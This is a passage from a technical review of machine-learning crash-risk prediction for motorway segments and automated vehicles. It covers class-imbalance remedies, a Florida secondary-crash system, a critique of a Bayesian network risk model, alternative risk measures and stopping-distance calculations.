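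Yu and colleagues trained the same network on data with different proportions of crashes to measure the effect. They labelled traffic dangerous when its score exceeded 0.5.

| Crashes to non-crashes | Recall | False alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.861 | 0.161 | 0.931 |
| 1:4 | 0.746 | 0.055 | 0.951 |
| 1:10 | 0.725 | 0.059 | 0.949 |
| 1:20 | 0.343 | 0.013 | 0.947 |
| 1:100 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.953 |
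| 1:100, with reweighted errors | 0.668 | 0.038 | 0.945 |

Recall almost disappeared at 1:100, but AUC did not fall because the network still ranked crashes above non-crashes about as well as before. Its scores had all moved towards zero, so hardly any exceeded the 0.5 threshold. A lower threshold would probably have recovered much of the lost recall.

The last row shows the remedy Yu and colleagues chose, focal loss, which changes the penalty for each error during training. Crashes get a larger weight, and in this version the penalty for a non-crash is multiplied by its score raised to the fifth power. That factor is 0.00001 for a non-crash scoring 0.1 and about 0.03 for one scoring 0.5, so training concentrates on the safe cases that look dangerous. Recall rose to 0.668, which made the 0.5 threshold usable, but AUC was slightly lower than with ordinary training, so the ranking did not improve.

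Most researchers change the data instead. Undersampling removes non-crash cases until the classes are closer in size, for example by keeping only four matched controls per crash. Undersampling is simple and makes training faster, but it discards information about safe traffic. A more selective version, edited nearest neighbours (ENN), removes cases whose labels differ from those of most of their neighbours, which makes the boundary between the classes clearer.

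Oversampling adds crash cases. Copying the existing ones encourages the classifier to memorise them, so many researchers use the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique (SMOTE). The program picks a crash case a and one of its nearest crash neighbours b, then creates a new case between them:

new case = a + u(b − a)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If a has a mean speed of 60 km/h and a standard deviation of 18, b has 50 and 22, and u is 0.25, the new case has a mean speed of 57.5 and a standard deviation of 19. This works badly if the traffic between two crash cases is actually safe. Man notes that critics also blame SMOTE for overfitting, which means learning details of the training data that do not hold elsewhere.

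*Time Series Classification using Imbalanced Learning for Real-time Safety Assessment* (Katrakazas, Antoniou and Yannis) found that balancing the data with SMOTE combined with ENN gave better results than undersampling alone. Neural networks were better at identifying collision-prone conditions in speed records of one to three minutes, and random forests were better in longer ones. In the related paper, Katrakazas, Antoniou and Yannis (2019) report that balancing improved results by up to 40%. The data came from a driving simulator, so the best record length may be different on a real road.

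Generative networks can produce more varied artificial crashes. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial cases, and a second compares them with real ones. In the Wasserstein version that Man used, the second network estimates how far the artificial cases, as a group, are from the real ones, and training the generator reduces that distance.

Man compared the generative network with SMOTE, with a SMOTE variant that creates more of its cases where crashes are hard to distinguish from safe traffic, and with methods that reweight errors or combine several classifiers. The generative network gave the highest AUC. The best model, a deep neural network trained on one collision for every two non-collisions, had an AUC of 0.86 and a recall of 0.63 at a 7% false alarm rate.

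Man trained the classifier on a sample of 500,000 non-crash cases because computing power was limited. If all of them were in the training set, the two-to-one ratio of non-crash to crash cases required about 250,000 crash cases, nearly a thousand for every real one. However realistic they are, the generated cases can only be variations on the 257 real ones. At the same detection and false alarm rates, a year of M1 traffic would produce about 160 correct warnings and 700,000 false alarms, so the false alarm rate is less impressive than it looks.

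### Setting the threshold

When a classifier is trained on rebalanced data, its score is not the probability of a crash. If the normal traffic in the training data was sampled at random, a standard correction multiplies the score's odds by the real ratio of crashes to non-crashes and divides them by the ratio in training. For example, if the training ratio was 1:4 and the real ratio is 1:39,000, a score of 0.5 corresponds to even odds of a crash in the training data but odds of 1 to 9,750 on the road. A planner that treated the uncorrected score as a probability would greatly overestimate the danger.

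The correction does not change the order of the scores, and developers still have to decide where to divide them. Yu and colleagues kept the common value of 0.5 and accepted only models with a false alarm rate below 10%. For their crash detection program, Liang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

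In the final test, the score was 0.84. Precision falls as crashes become rarer, so a threshold that gives the best F1 score on data with many crashes would usually be too low on a real road.

### Common designs from 2003 to 2018

The review by Hossain and colleagues describes the field before deep learning became common. Most of the studies it covers came from North America, and 50 relied entirely on loop detectors, typically about 0.8 km apart. Some studies used only the detector nearest the crash, others used two on each side, and a few used four upstream and two downstream. Researchers agreed more about timing, and 44 studies used the period from 5 to 10 minutes before the crash.

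Forty studies used some form of logistic regression, 11 used Bayesian networks, nine used neural networks and seven used support vector machines. Only 30 studies had more than 500 cases. Because they had little data and many possible features, researchers often used a random forest to choose the most useful features before training another classifier.

Hossain and colleagues found that models in the top 15% of studies detected more than 81.4% of crashes, and that models in 15% of studies had false alarm rates below 6.02%. They calculated these figures separately, so the two may come from different studies and do not describe a typical good model. A table of nine earlier studies in the paper by Yu and colleagues better shows the trade-off between detecting crashes and avoiding false alarms. Two models with false alarm rates of about 10% detected 46% and 50% of crashes, while two with rates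 of about 45% detected 69% and 75%.

Even these comparisons are rough because the studies used different roads, comparison periods and proportions of crashes. A deep neural network trained on a full data set without matched sampling had the highest accuracy in the review, 96%, but accuracy is a poor measure when crashes are so rare.

### Secondary crashes in Florida

A secondary crash happens in the congestion or disruption caused by an earlier, primary crash. *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* (Han, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to predict secondary crashes on three freeways in central Florida. Earlier systems often needed the severity or duration of the primary crash, which police may take days to confirm. This one uses only data on traffic, weather and road layout, which are available immediately.

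The researchers studied 481 miles of I-4, I-75 and I-95, counting both directions, and divided them into 1,278 segments. They found 21,236 crashes from 2019 to 2022 in police and other records. Microwave detectors measured speed, volume and occupancy every 30 seconds, which they averaged over 5-minute intervals.

A crash counted as secondary if it occurred up to two miles upstream of an earlier crash and up to two hours after it, and if speed on its road segment had fallen more than a quarter of a standard deviation below the usual mean for that time. This gave 513 secondary crashes, 486 primary crashes and 20,237 others.

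The system combines three models:

| Model | Question | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary crash | Will this crash lead to another? | 0.359 | 0.654 |
| Secondary crash 1 | Does upstream traffic differ from traffic after an ordinary crash? | 0.563 | 0.744 |
| Secondary crash 2 | Does upstream traffic differ from traffic with no crash? | 0.844 | 0.902 |
| Combined | Does any of the three models predict a secondary crash? | 0.910 | 0.952 |

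Han and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 0.20 for the comparison. Each of the three models contains six classifiers and uses the highest of their scores. For the two secondary crash models, the researchers used data from 5 to 25 minutes before the crash. They started the window at the secondary crash site and moved it towards the primary crash for earlier periods, following the congestion back to its source. This raised AUC by 5 to 6% compared with a window fixed in one place.

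The choice of comparison traffic mattered more than the choice of classifier. In the second secondary crash model, five of the six classifiers had AUCs between 0.861 and 0.880, and the support vector machine had an AUC of 0.789. AUC differed by 0.158 between the two secondary crash models, which use the same six classifiers. Traffic before a secondary crash is easier to distinguish from traffic on an ordinary day than from traffic in the aftermath of another crash.

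Part of that advantage comes from counting a crash as secondary only if traffic was slower than usual, so the model learned that low speed predicts secondary crashes. This objection applies less to speed variation. In the first secondary crash model, which compares one crash's aftermath with another's, the most important feature was the coefficient of variation of speed on the segment 5 to 10 minutes before the secondary crash.

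The combined system had an AUC of 0.901 with traffic data alone, 0.928 with weather added, and 0.952 with road layout added as well. In the primary crash model, risk was higher on stretches without exits, perhaps because drivers could not leave the congestion.

The voting rule labels traffic dangerous if any one model does, so combining the models reduces missed crashes but can only add false alarms. If three models each had a 20% false alarm rate and made independent errors, their combined rate would be 49%. To keep the combined rate at 20%, the separate models need stricter thresholds, unless their false alarms almost always coincide.

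Han and colleagues compare their result with earlier work, including a 2025 model that identified 76.6% of secondary crashes using a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The data sets differ, so the comparison does not establish which method is better. Randomly dividing the Florida data into training and test cases may also have improved the result, because crashes from the same period and stretch of road could appear in both.

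Florida's transport department uses the system in its regional traffic management centre. When a crash occurs, the system checks the segment where it happened and five upstream segments every minute for two hours. If a score exceeds the threshold, the system warns traffic managers, who can then try to prevent a second crash. An update takes 38 seconds on average.

From 1 November to 18 December 2023, with a threshold of 0.9, the system predicted 19 of 24 secondary crashes, a recall of 0.79. With so few crashes, the true recall could plausibly be from 0.58 to 0.93. The false alarm rate was 0.34, well above the 0.20 in the test. After each crash, the system labels six segments every minute for two hours, for a total of 720 labels. If the 0.34 rate applies to each label, a crash that led to no other would produce about 245 false alarms.

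## Combining the segment's label with the risk from individual vehicles

A traffic manager can check a warning against camera pictures before acting on it, but an automated vehicle needs a fixed rule for combining the label with the positions and speeds that its own sensors measure. Katrakazas's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Developing an advanced collision risk model for autonomous vehicles*, aimed to join the two research traditions. *A new methodology for collision risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Katrakazas, Quddus and Chen, 2017) presented an early version that took its labels from a random forest. The 2019 paper by the same three researchers is the fullest account, and it uses other classifiers and includes data from a real drive.

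### The four layers of the 2019 model

The model is a dynamic Bayesian network. When used for driving, these networks usually have three layers: the context of each vehicle's motion (such as its manoeuvre), the vehicle's physical state, and the sensor measurements. Katrakazas and colleagues split the context layer in two, which gives four layers.

| Layer | What it describes | Values | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
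| Segment-level risk, S | Traffic on the ego vehicle's road segment | Safe or collision-prone | Observed |
| Vehicle-level risk, V | Whether a nearby vehicle is a threat, and on which kind of segment | Four combinations | Hidden |
| Motion, K | The vehicle's true position, heading and speed | Continuous | Hidden |
| Measurements, Z | Position, heading and speed according to the sensors | Continuous | Observed |

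Each layer influences the one below it. Whether traffic is collision-prone affects how likely a vehicle is to be a threat, and a threatening vehicle moves differently from a harmless one. A vehicle's motion, along with sensor error, determines the measurements. The calculation works in reverse, estimating the hidden layers from the measurements.

The joint distribution gives the probability of any complete history of the scene:

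P(S, V, K, Z) = P(start) × ∏ [ P(Sₙ(t)) × P(Vₙ(t) | V(t−1), K(t−1), Sₙ(t)) × P(Kₙ(t) | Vₙ(t−1), Kₙ(t−1), Vₙ(t)) × P(Zₙ(t) | Kₙ(t)) ]

The symbol ∏ denotes the product of the bracketed term over every vehicle n and time step t. V and K without a subscript cover all the vehicles in the scene.

P(Sₙ(t)) is the probability that the segment is collision-prone, which is the same for every vehicle on it. The next term accounts for interactions between vehicles by making the risk from each one depend on what all of them were doing a moment earlier. The term for K predicts each vehicle's motion with a "bicycle model", a simplified car with one wheel on each axle. The last term describes sensor error with a Student's t distribution, which allows for occasional large errors, so a single bad radar reading has little effect on the estimate.

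The goal is to estimate the probability that vehicle n is driving dangerously, given the segment's label and all the measurements so far. If this probability exceeds a threshold λ, the vehicle counts as a threat. Calculating it exactly is impractical, so Katrakazas and colleagues propose a particle filter. The filter keeps many complete guesses about the hidden variables, moves each guess forward one time step, and gives more weight to those that match the new measurements. The estimated probability is the share of the total weight held by guesses in which vehicle n is dangerous.

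The published tests cover only the top two layers of the network and treat the vehicles' motion and earlier risk as known.

### Why the label counts as observed

A vehicle's sensors deliver many new readings between two labels, but no new traffic data arrive for estimating the segment's state. Katrakazas and colleagues therefore treat the label as an observation that stays the same until the next one arrives, which also leaves fewer hidden variables to estimate.

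The drawback is that an observed variable in a Bayesian network has a known value, whereas the label is a classifier's estimate. A more common design would make the true traffic state a hidden variable and treat the label as a noisy measurement of it, as the model already does with measured speed. Katrakazas and colleagues include the classifier's errors later, in a danger score.

### Three indicators and one score

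The score replaces the vehicle-level term of the joint distribution with an average of three indicators.

The closeness indicator is 1 for a vehicle whose time to collision is below a critical value, and 0 otherwise. The history indicator is 1 if any vehicle in the scene was dangerous at the previous time step. The label indicator is a coefficient between 0 and 1 that depends on the label, the history indicator and how well the classifier performed in testing.

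The 30-second classifier in the paper is a k-nearest-neighbours program trained on simulated traffic for the M62 motorway in England. Its accuracy was 0.7756, its recall 0.7714 and its specificity 0.7771, which give these coefficients:

| Label | Dangerous vehicle at the previous step | Formula | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | (accuracy + recall) / 2 | 0.7735 |
| Dangerous | No | 1 − specificity | 0.2229 |
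| Safe | Yes | 1 − recall | 0.2286 |
| Safe | No | 1 − (accuracy + specificity) / 2 | 0.2237 |

The published formula for the score adds up the indicators and divides by 3N, where N is the number of vehicles the ego vehicle can sense. It is ambiguous, because it doesn't make clear whether the history and label indicators count once or once for every vehicle. If they count for every vehicle, the formula simplifies to

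score = (m + h + c) / 3

where m is the share of sensed vehicles that are too close, h is the history indicator and c is the coefficient from the table. Without a label, the score is (m + h) / 2. This is a reconstruction, and the numbers below depend on it.

Suppose the ego vehicle senses five vehicles, one of which is dangerous now and was dangerous a moment ago. Then m is 0.2 and h is 1. With a dangerous label, the score is (0.2 + 1 + 0.7735) / 3, or 0.66. With a safe label, it is (0.2 + 1 + 0.2286) / 3, or 0.48. Without a label, it is 0.60. The next table gives these scores for the numbers of vehicles that Katrakazas and colleagues used, always with one dangerous vehicle.

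| Vehicles sensed | Dangerous label | No label | Safe label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

In the top row, the dangerous label lowers the score. Adding a third number to an average raises it only if that number is higher than the average of the other two. A dangerous label therefore lowers the score whenever more than about 55% of the sensed vehicles are dangerous, which is when the warning matters most to the ego vehicle's safety.

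The score also falls as traffic gets denser, even though the dangerous vehicle is just as close. It is the same for every vehicle in the scene because it sums indicators over all of them, so a planner would still have to check each vehicle's time to collision to find out which one to avoid.

### Artificial scenarios and 48 seconds on the M1

Katrakazas and colleagues first calculated scores for invented situations. In one, a dangerous vehicle appears 10 seconds into a 30-second label period. In another, a vehicle drives dangerously for 80 seconds of a 5-minute label period while the number of vehicles nearby varies at random. That situation uses a classifier trained on collisions in Athens.

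They then used measurements from an instrumented car that a person drove down the M1 from Loughborough to Watford Gap services on 23 April 2017. The drive lasted about an hour. They analysed the 48 seconds from 11:05:37 to 11:06:25 because the number of dangerous vehicles peaked then. A vehicle counted as dangerous if its TTC was below 1.5 s, compared with 1.3 s for the conflicts in their simulation.

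Katrakazas and colleagues calculated the scores for the M1 traffic that morning twice, first assuming the label was "dangerous" and then assuming it was "safe". They assumed these labels rather than getting them from a classifier. They did this for four classifiers, with averaging periods of 30 seconds and 1, 3 and 5 minutes.

When the segment was labelled dangerous and at least one vehicle was dangerous, the score rose by about 6% with the 30-second classifier and by up to 9% with the 5-minute one. The abstract of the published version, by Katrakazas and colleagues, gives the maximum as 10%. When no vehicle was dangerous, this label raised the score by up to 14%. When the segment was labelled safe, the vehicle's own data worked better, giving scores up to 8% higher for the dangerous vehicles.

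The reconstruction matches some of these results. It gives a rise of 5.8 percentage points for the 30-second classifier with five vehicles, and 9 points for the 5-minute classifier with eleven. It doesn't match the results for a safe label from the 30-second classifier, where it gives a drop of at least 9 points, or for cases with no dangerous vehicle, where it gives a rise of only 7 points. Katrakazas and colleagues also report that the benefit of a dangerous label shrinks as the number of vehicles grows, but in the reconstruction it increases. Counting the label indicator only once, and dividing by 3N even without a label, would make the benefit shrink, but a safe label would then also raise the score, which contradicts their results.

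### What the tests establish

Under either reading, the rise follows from the formula. The researchers calculated the label indicator, a constant, from the classifier's test results before looking at the M1 data. The drive supplied only the number of vehicles and their times to collision. Data from a different road at a different hour would have changed the size of the rise, but could not have shown whether the higher score was more correct.

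Katrakazas and colleagues write that the label improves the identification of a dangerous road user, but their evidence is that the score rose for vehicles they had already classed as dangerous. Testing the claim would require comparing the scores with collisions or near misses that the score itself did not define, which they did not do. Their simulated traffic contained no automated vehicles, and they neither ran the risk model in the simulation nor used it to drive a vehicle.

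*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) makes a similar objection to the whole class of methods that base scores on measures such as TTC. It argues that these scores depend mainly on the assumptions behind the measures, since nobody has calibrated them directly against observed collisions.

TTC also counted twice in the M1 test, because a TTC below 1.5 s set both the closeness indicator and the history indicator to 1 for any vehicle.

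Ordinary overtaking may also have affected the count of dangerous vehicles. The closeness indicator uses TTC without the accompanying formula for the closest distance. If the ego vehicle passes a lorry in the next lane with a speed difference of 20 km/h, TTC falls below 1.5 s over the last 8 m before they draw level, even though they are in no danger of touching. Katrakazas and colleagues mention no check that would exclude such cases.

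The history indicator creates a practical problem that doesn't arise in the tests. Suppose a vehicle counts as dangerous once the score exceeds 0.65, an example threshold from the paper. When one of five vehicles first comes too close on a segment labeled dangerous, the history indicator is still 0, so the coefficient is 0.2229 and the score is only 0.14. The vehicle therefore doesn't count as dangerous, so the history indicator stays at 0 and the score never rises. A working system would need a different rule for the first moment of danger, such as relying on TTC alone.

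### Why the coefficient is not a probability of danger

The probability that a segment labelled dangerous is actually dangerous is the classifier's precision. Katrakazas and colleagues instead use the average of accuracy and recall, which can be much higher.

In the simulated data, one in four cases was dangerous. Out of 1,000 simulated cases, the 30-second classifier would correctly label 193 of the 250 dangerous ones and wrongly label 167 of the 750 safe ones as dangerous. Its precision is therefore 193 / 360, or 54%, while the coefficient is 77%. Precision would be even lower on a real road.

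A program that labelled every case dangerous would have a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0.25 on the same data, so its coefficient would be 0.625. In the five-vehicle example, that would raise the score from 0.60 to 0.61, even though the label contains no information.

The coefficient can also be higher for a classifier whose dangerous labels are less often correct. The 1-minute classifier had a recall of 0.6886 and a false alarm rate of 0.0004, so nearly all of its dangerous labels in the simulated data were correct. The 5-minute classifier had a precision of about 57%, but its coefficient is slightly higher (0.815 against 0.805), so it had the greatest influence on the scores. Katrakazas and colleagues attribute that influence to its ability to detect both dangerous and safe traffic.

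The coefficients for a scene with no dangerous vehicle nearby are harder to defend. This case motivates the approach, because the sensors detect nothing and only the label can indicate danger ahead. With the 30-second classifier, the coefficient is 0.2229 for a dangerous label and 0.2237 for a safe one, so the label makes almost no difference, and the safe label has the slightly higher coefficient when it should have the lower one. With the 1-minute classifier, the coefficients are 0.0004 and 0.039, so a safe label raises the score far more than a dangerous one.

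This happens whenever specificity is higher than recall. The formula uses the false alarm rate as the coefficient for a dangerous label, so the fewer false alarms a classifier raises, the less weight its warnings get. The coefficients cause this problem however one reads the formula for the score.

A sounder calculation would account for how much more often nearby vehicles drive dangerously in collision-prone traffic than in safe traffic, which the paper never estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of encounters are dangerous in collision-prone traffic and 2% in safe traffic. If 54% of dangerous labels are correct, the risk under a dangerous label is 0.54 × 4% + 0.46 × 2%, or about 3.1%. Under a safe label, which is wrong 9% of the time in the simulated data, it is about 2.2%. The risk is therefore about 40% higher under a dangerous label than under a safe one, even though it is twice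 as high in collision-prone traffic as in safe traffic. Recordings of individual vehicles on segments with known labels could supply the actual percentages.

### Inconsistent figures

The paper gives the specificity of the 30-second classifier as 0.7771 in the text and 0.9171 in a summary table. Only 0.7771 is consistent with the table's false alarm rate of 0.2229 and with the published accuracy. With three safe cases for every dangerous one, a specificity of 0.7771 gives an accuracy of (0.7714 + 3 × 0.7771) / 4, or 0.7757, almost exactly the published value, whereas 0.9171 would give 0.88. The Athens classifier had a specificity of 0.9171, so that figure probably ended up in the wrong row.

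The 5-minute example has another discrepancy. When the segment is labelled dangerous but no vehicle is, the coefficient should be one minus the specificity of the Athens classifier, or 0.083. Katrakazas and colleagues instead use 0.1217, the coefficient for a safe label. As a result, the two labels have the same effect in their example whenever no vehicle is dangerous. With the correct figure, a safe label would raise the score more than a dangerous one in this case.

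Neither error changes the main result, because the rise with a dangerous vehicle nearby depends on accuracy and recall.

Katrakazas and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are not high enough, that the scenarios rest on assumptions, and that they lacked detailed data on the vehicles. They also say that the model needs further calibration for safe labels and that the vehicle should trust its own sensors more when the label is safe. They call the higher score when no danger is imminent a potential drawback, though one a planner could use as a reason for extra caution.

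### Labels that last minutes and decisions that take a fraction of a second

The radar on the instrumented car updated about 15 times a second, so a 30-second label stays the same for about 450 updates and a 5-minute label for about 4,500. A critical encounter is much shorter than either label period, because vehicles with a TTC below 1.5 s will either collide or move apart within a few seconds. The 80 seconds of dangerous driving in the artificial scenario therefore could not be a single encounter of this kind.

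The label therefore contains no information about when to brake. Katrakazas and colleagues argue that the label helps identify a dangerous vehicle faster, because the score reaches a warning threshold sooner. In the reconstruction, however, the score jumps when the closeness and history indicators change, and the label affects only how high it jumps. With five vehicles and a threshold of 0.65, the score reaches the threshold if the segment is labelled dangerous, but not otherwise.

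In effect, the label changes the threshold for the score based on the vehicle's own data. A combined score of 0.65 corresponds to a vehicle-only score of 0.59 under a dangerous label and 0.86 under a safe one. With one dangerous vehicle in the scene, a warning occurs if the ego vehicle senses:

- up to five vehicles, when the label is dangerous
- up to three vehicles, when there is no label
- only the dangerous vehicle itself, when the label is safe

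Lowering the warning threshold in collision-prone traffic is reasonable, because the threshold only needs to change as often as the label does, and the vehicle's sensors still determine when to warn. Raising the threshold in traffic labelled safe is much riskier. The 30-second classifier labels 23% of dangerous cases as safe, and the vehicle would then ignore a threat that its own sensors had detected. A cautious designer could use the label only to raise the vehicle's own risk estimate.

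### Earlier models for intersections

The 2019 model builds on two earlier networks that also accounted for interactions between vehicles. In both, the context describes the individual vehicles in the scene, so it can change as quickly as they do.

Agamennoni, Nieto and Nebot (2012), in *Estimation of Multivehicle Dynamics by Considering Contextual Information*, started from human drivers' ability to put themselves in other drivers' position. They argued that an autonomous vehicle needs a high-level description of the traffic around it. The context layer of their network represents the geometric and dynamic relationships between vehicles. Katrakazas and colleagues took their formulas for TTC and closest distance, and their description of sensor error, from this work. Lefèvre and colleagues considered this network, among others, too slow for real-time use.

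*Risk Assessment at Road Intersections* first outlined a model that compares what a driver intends to do with what the traffic rules require. At a junction without traffic lights, both the intention and the requirement can be "go" or "stop". Risk is the probability that a driver intends to go when the rules require stopping.

At a give-way junction, the program works out the expectation by projecting each vehicle forward at constant speed until it reaches the junction. It then finds the smallest gap between the arrival of the vehicle that must give way and the later arrival of a vehicle with priority. If a car on the side road would arrive in 3 s and a car on the main road in 5 s, the gap is 2 s. Statistics on the gaps drivers accept give the probability that 2 s is too short, which is the probability that the side-road car should stop.

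The program estimates the driver's intention from the car's speed and position, since a driver who plans to stop slows down differently from one who doesn't. It also assumes that drivers mostly obey the rules. If the driver's previous intention agrees with the current expectation, the driver keeps that intention with a probability of 0.9. Otherwise, "go" and "stop" are equally likely. Lefèvre and colleagues chose 0.9 by hand and note that it should ideally come from data. A particle filter with 400 guesses estimates the intention and the expectation together, and the program warns if the risk exceeds 0.3.

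The program warned of all 240 simulated collisions at least 0.6 s in advance, and of 80% of them at least 2 s in advance. It detected drivers about a second earlier, on average, when they ignored a stop sign than when they stopped and then pulled out, because drivers who stopped gave no warning until they accelerated, while the others had already failed to slow down on the approach. Left turns across oncoming traffic were the hardest to predict because no line on the road shows where the driver should wait.

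None of the 240 safe simulations caused a false alarm, but the vehicles in them always passed at least 3 s apart, so closer passes that were still safe were not tested. The field trials used two cars that exchanged their positions and speeds by radio ten times a second. In all 90 dangerous trials, the warning came early enough for the driver to brake and avoid a collision. None of the 20 safe trials caused a false alarm, although with so few trials the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

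This is much stronger evidence than the 2019 model has, because the researchers staged the danger independently of the score, ran the program in real time, and tested whether a warning came in time. The comparison is not entirely fair, since a junction has clear rules about who should stop, while a motorway has no equivalent rule for most of what drivers do. The intersection model also measures only whether drivers are breaking the rules, so it would give no warning of a queue in which everyone is driving correctly. A segment label could help in such cases.

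### Other ways to include context

A researcher combining a label with vehicle-level risk today could choose from several better-founded methods, although none of those below uses a segment's label.

One option is to let the context multiply the risk. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskNet*, base the risk from each road user on the energy of a possible collision:

E = ½ × k × C × (m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)) × v²

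Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two vehicles, v is their relative speed, k represents how dangerous that type of road user is, and C represents the surroundings, such as speed limits, signals and lane boundaries. Dividing E by the distance between the vehicles gives a "force" that measures the risk. For two 1,500 kg cars closing at 10 m/s, with k and C both equal to 1, E is 37,500 joules, and at a distance of 30 m the force is 1,250 newtons. If C rises to 1.2, the force rises to 1,500 newtons.

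A segment's label could affect the risk through C. A dangerous label would then always raise the risk from a vehicle that already poses some, which an average does not guarantee, and the increase would be larger for a more dangerous vehicle. But if two vehicles travel at the same speed, v is zero and so is the risk, whatever the value of C. At this stage, the calculation misses the danger of a short gap, as TTC does. The full method also uses a neural network to predict several possible paths for each vehicle, which can show that the gap may close. In tests on recorded traffic from motorways, junctions and roundabouts, the full method outperformed TTC and several other measures.

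Another option is to calculate the probability of a collision and weight it by severity. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) does this by defining risk as the expected severity of a collision. Its program covers each vehicle with overlapping circles so it can quickly check whether the two vehicles touch. It adds up the severity over all the positions, headings and speeds the other vehicle might have, weighted by how likely each one is. Because the circles extend slightly beyond the real vehicles, the program tends to overestimate the collision probability.

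With three circles per vehicle, one estimate takes 0.43 milliseconds on a laptop, fast enough for a planner to compare many possible paths. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the method only on calculated examples, in which the vehicles pass through each other. A side impact at the driver's door scored higher than one near the rear, but this reflects severity weights that the researchers chose themselves. Developers could include a segment's label by assuming a wider range of possible speeds and positions for other vehicles in collision-prone traffic. They could check that change against recordings, which is not possible with an average of accuracy and recall.

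Shared data can also change the estimate directly, by an amount that depends on their reliability. *Automotive Collision Risk Estimation Under Cooperative Sensing* (LaChapelle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2020) divides the road into a grid and estimates the probability that each cell is occupied. Each cell starts at 50%, and each sensor reading, from the ego vehicle or another one, counts as evidence for or against occupancy. If a cell starts with one imaginary observation for occupancy and one against, and three readings of equal weight then find it empty, the probability falls to 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, and the estimate becomes less uncertain.

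The weight of a sensor reading depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the sensor detects an object when the cell is occupied than when it is empty. The same principle would suit a traffic classifier. For the 30-second classifier, the likelihood ratio of a dangerous label is recall divided by the false alarm rate, 0.7714 / 0.2229, or about 3.5, so the label would multiply the odds that the segment is collision-prone by that amount. A classifier that labelled every segment dangerous would have a ratio of 1, and its labels would not change the odds.

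LaChapelle and colleagues tested their method with two cars at a junction in Austin, Texas, where a bus blocked much of the ego vehicle's view. With the other car's data, the ego vehicle could detect a pedestrian crossing behind the bus and confirm that other hidden areas were empty. Its estimated risk and the uncertainty both fell. The test covered a single scene without a collision, so it demonstrates the method but cannot establish its accuracy.

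The more recent *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) compares its risk score, FutureRisk, with collisions. FutureRisk measures how closely and for how long a vehicle's interactions approach an unsafe state. The time margin that counts as safe depends on the context. On two data sets with labelled collisions, FutureRisk agreed with the labels better than existing measures did, and it also worked on data sets it had not been trained on. Its context comes from the interactions between nearby road users, so the benefit of adding a segment's label remains untested.

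## How the vehicle drives more cautiously

When the segment ahead is labeled dangerous, the vehicle's planner has to decide how to change speed, distance, lane or route. Hossain and colleagues suggested using crash probabilities in trajectory planning but left the method to future research.

### Possible responses

The simplest response is to slow down. A lower speed shortens the stopping distance, gives the sensors more time to detect hazards and makes any collision less severe.

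The planner can also leave a longer gap, which helps if the car in front brakes suddenly. Liu and colleagues report in their survey of context-aware vehicles that adaptive cruise control can already lengthen the gap at high speed or in poor visibility, and that gaps under two seconds greatly raise the risk of a collision. Collision warnings and automatic brakes can also adjust their sensitivity based on road type, traffic density and weather. A road segment's dangerous-or-safe label could be another input to these systems.

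When speeds are uneven, a vehicle that changes lanes is more likely to move in front of a much faster one. The planner could postpone lane changes that only save time and require a larger gap for those needed to reach an exit. It should not postpone the exit lane changes for long, because the vehicle may then have to cross two lanes at the last moment.

Sampling the sensors more often helps only a little. Doubling the rate of a radar that updates 15 times a second would reveal a change at most 33 milliseconds sooner, and a car at 100 km/h travels only 0.9 m in that time. Using extra computing power to process the distant part of the camera image, where a stopped car first appears, may help more. Liu and colleagues recommend systems that limit sensing and computation in routine driving and increase both when the risk rises.

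A different route avoids the segment, but the detour has its own risks. If a 500 m segment labelled dangerous has three times the usual risk, driving through it adds as much risk as one extra kilometre of normal motorway. Replacing 5 km of motorway with 5 km of a road that is twice as risky per kilometre adds as much risk as five extra kilometres. Rerouting therefore makes sense mainly when the alternative is about as safe, or when many segments in a row are dangerous.

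Handing over to a human is usually the worst option, and is reasonable only if the request comes well before the dangerous segment. At 100 km/h, a person who needs 10 s to look up and understand the traffic would take control more than halfway through a 500 m segment if the request came at its start. If nobody responds, the vehicle has to keep driving itself or stop. Liu and colleagues describe systems for drowsy or incapacitated drivers that slow the car, keep it in its lane and stop it safely, but a stationary car on a collision-prone motorway is a new hazard.

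### How much a lower speed or longer gap gains

Stopping distance is the distance travelled before the brakes act plus the distance travelled while braking:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. The table assumes a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
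|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 13.9 m | 64.3 m | 78.2 m |
| 90 km/h | 12.5 m | 52.1 m | 64.6 m |
| 80 km/h | 11.1 m | 41.2 m | 52.3 m |

Slowing from 100 to 80 km/h reduces the speed by a fifth but the stopping distance by a third, because braking distance increases with the square of the speed. If a stationary queue comes into view 52.3 m ahead, a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h just stops in time, while one travelling at 100 km/h hits the queue at about 63 km/h.

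A longer gap helps when the car in front is moving. Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s², harder than the ego vehicle can. The car in front stops in 48.2 m, so the ego vehicle needs a gap of at least 30 m. With a one-second gap (27.8 m), the ego vehicle hits the other car at about 18 km/h, but with a two-second gap it stops with 25.6 m to spare.

The two measures protect against different dangers. If the car in front swerved around a stationary queue at the last moment, the two-second gap would give the ego vehicle 55.6 m to stop, but it would need 78.2 m. It could stop in time if it had slowed to 80 km/h and kept the 55.6 m gap.

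### Fixed thresholds and continuous costs

The simplest rule slows the vehicle by a set amount whenever the classifier's score is above a fixed threshold. This rule is easy to test and explain, and it works with any score that ranks traffic correctly. However, a tiny change in the score near the threshold can cause a large change in driving.

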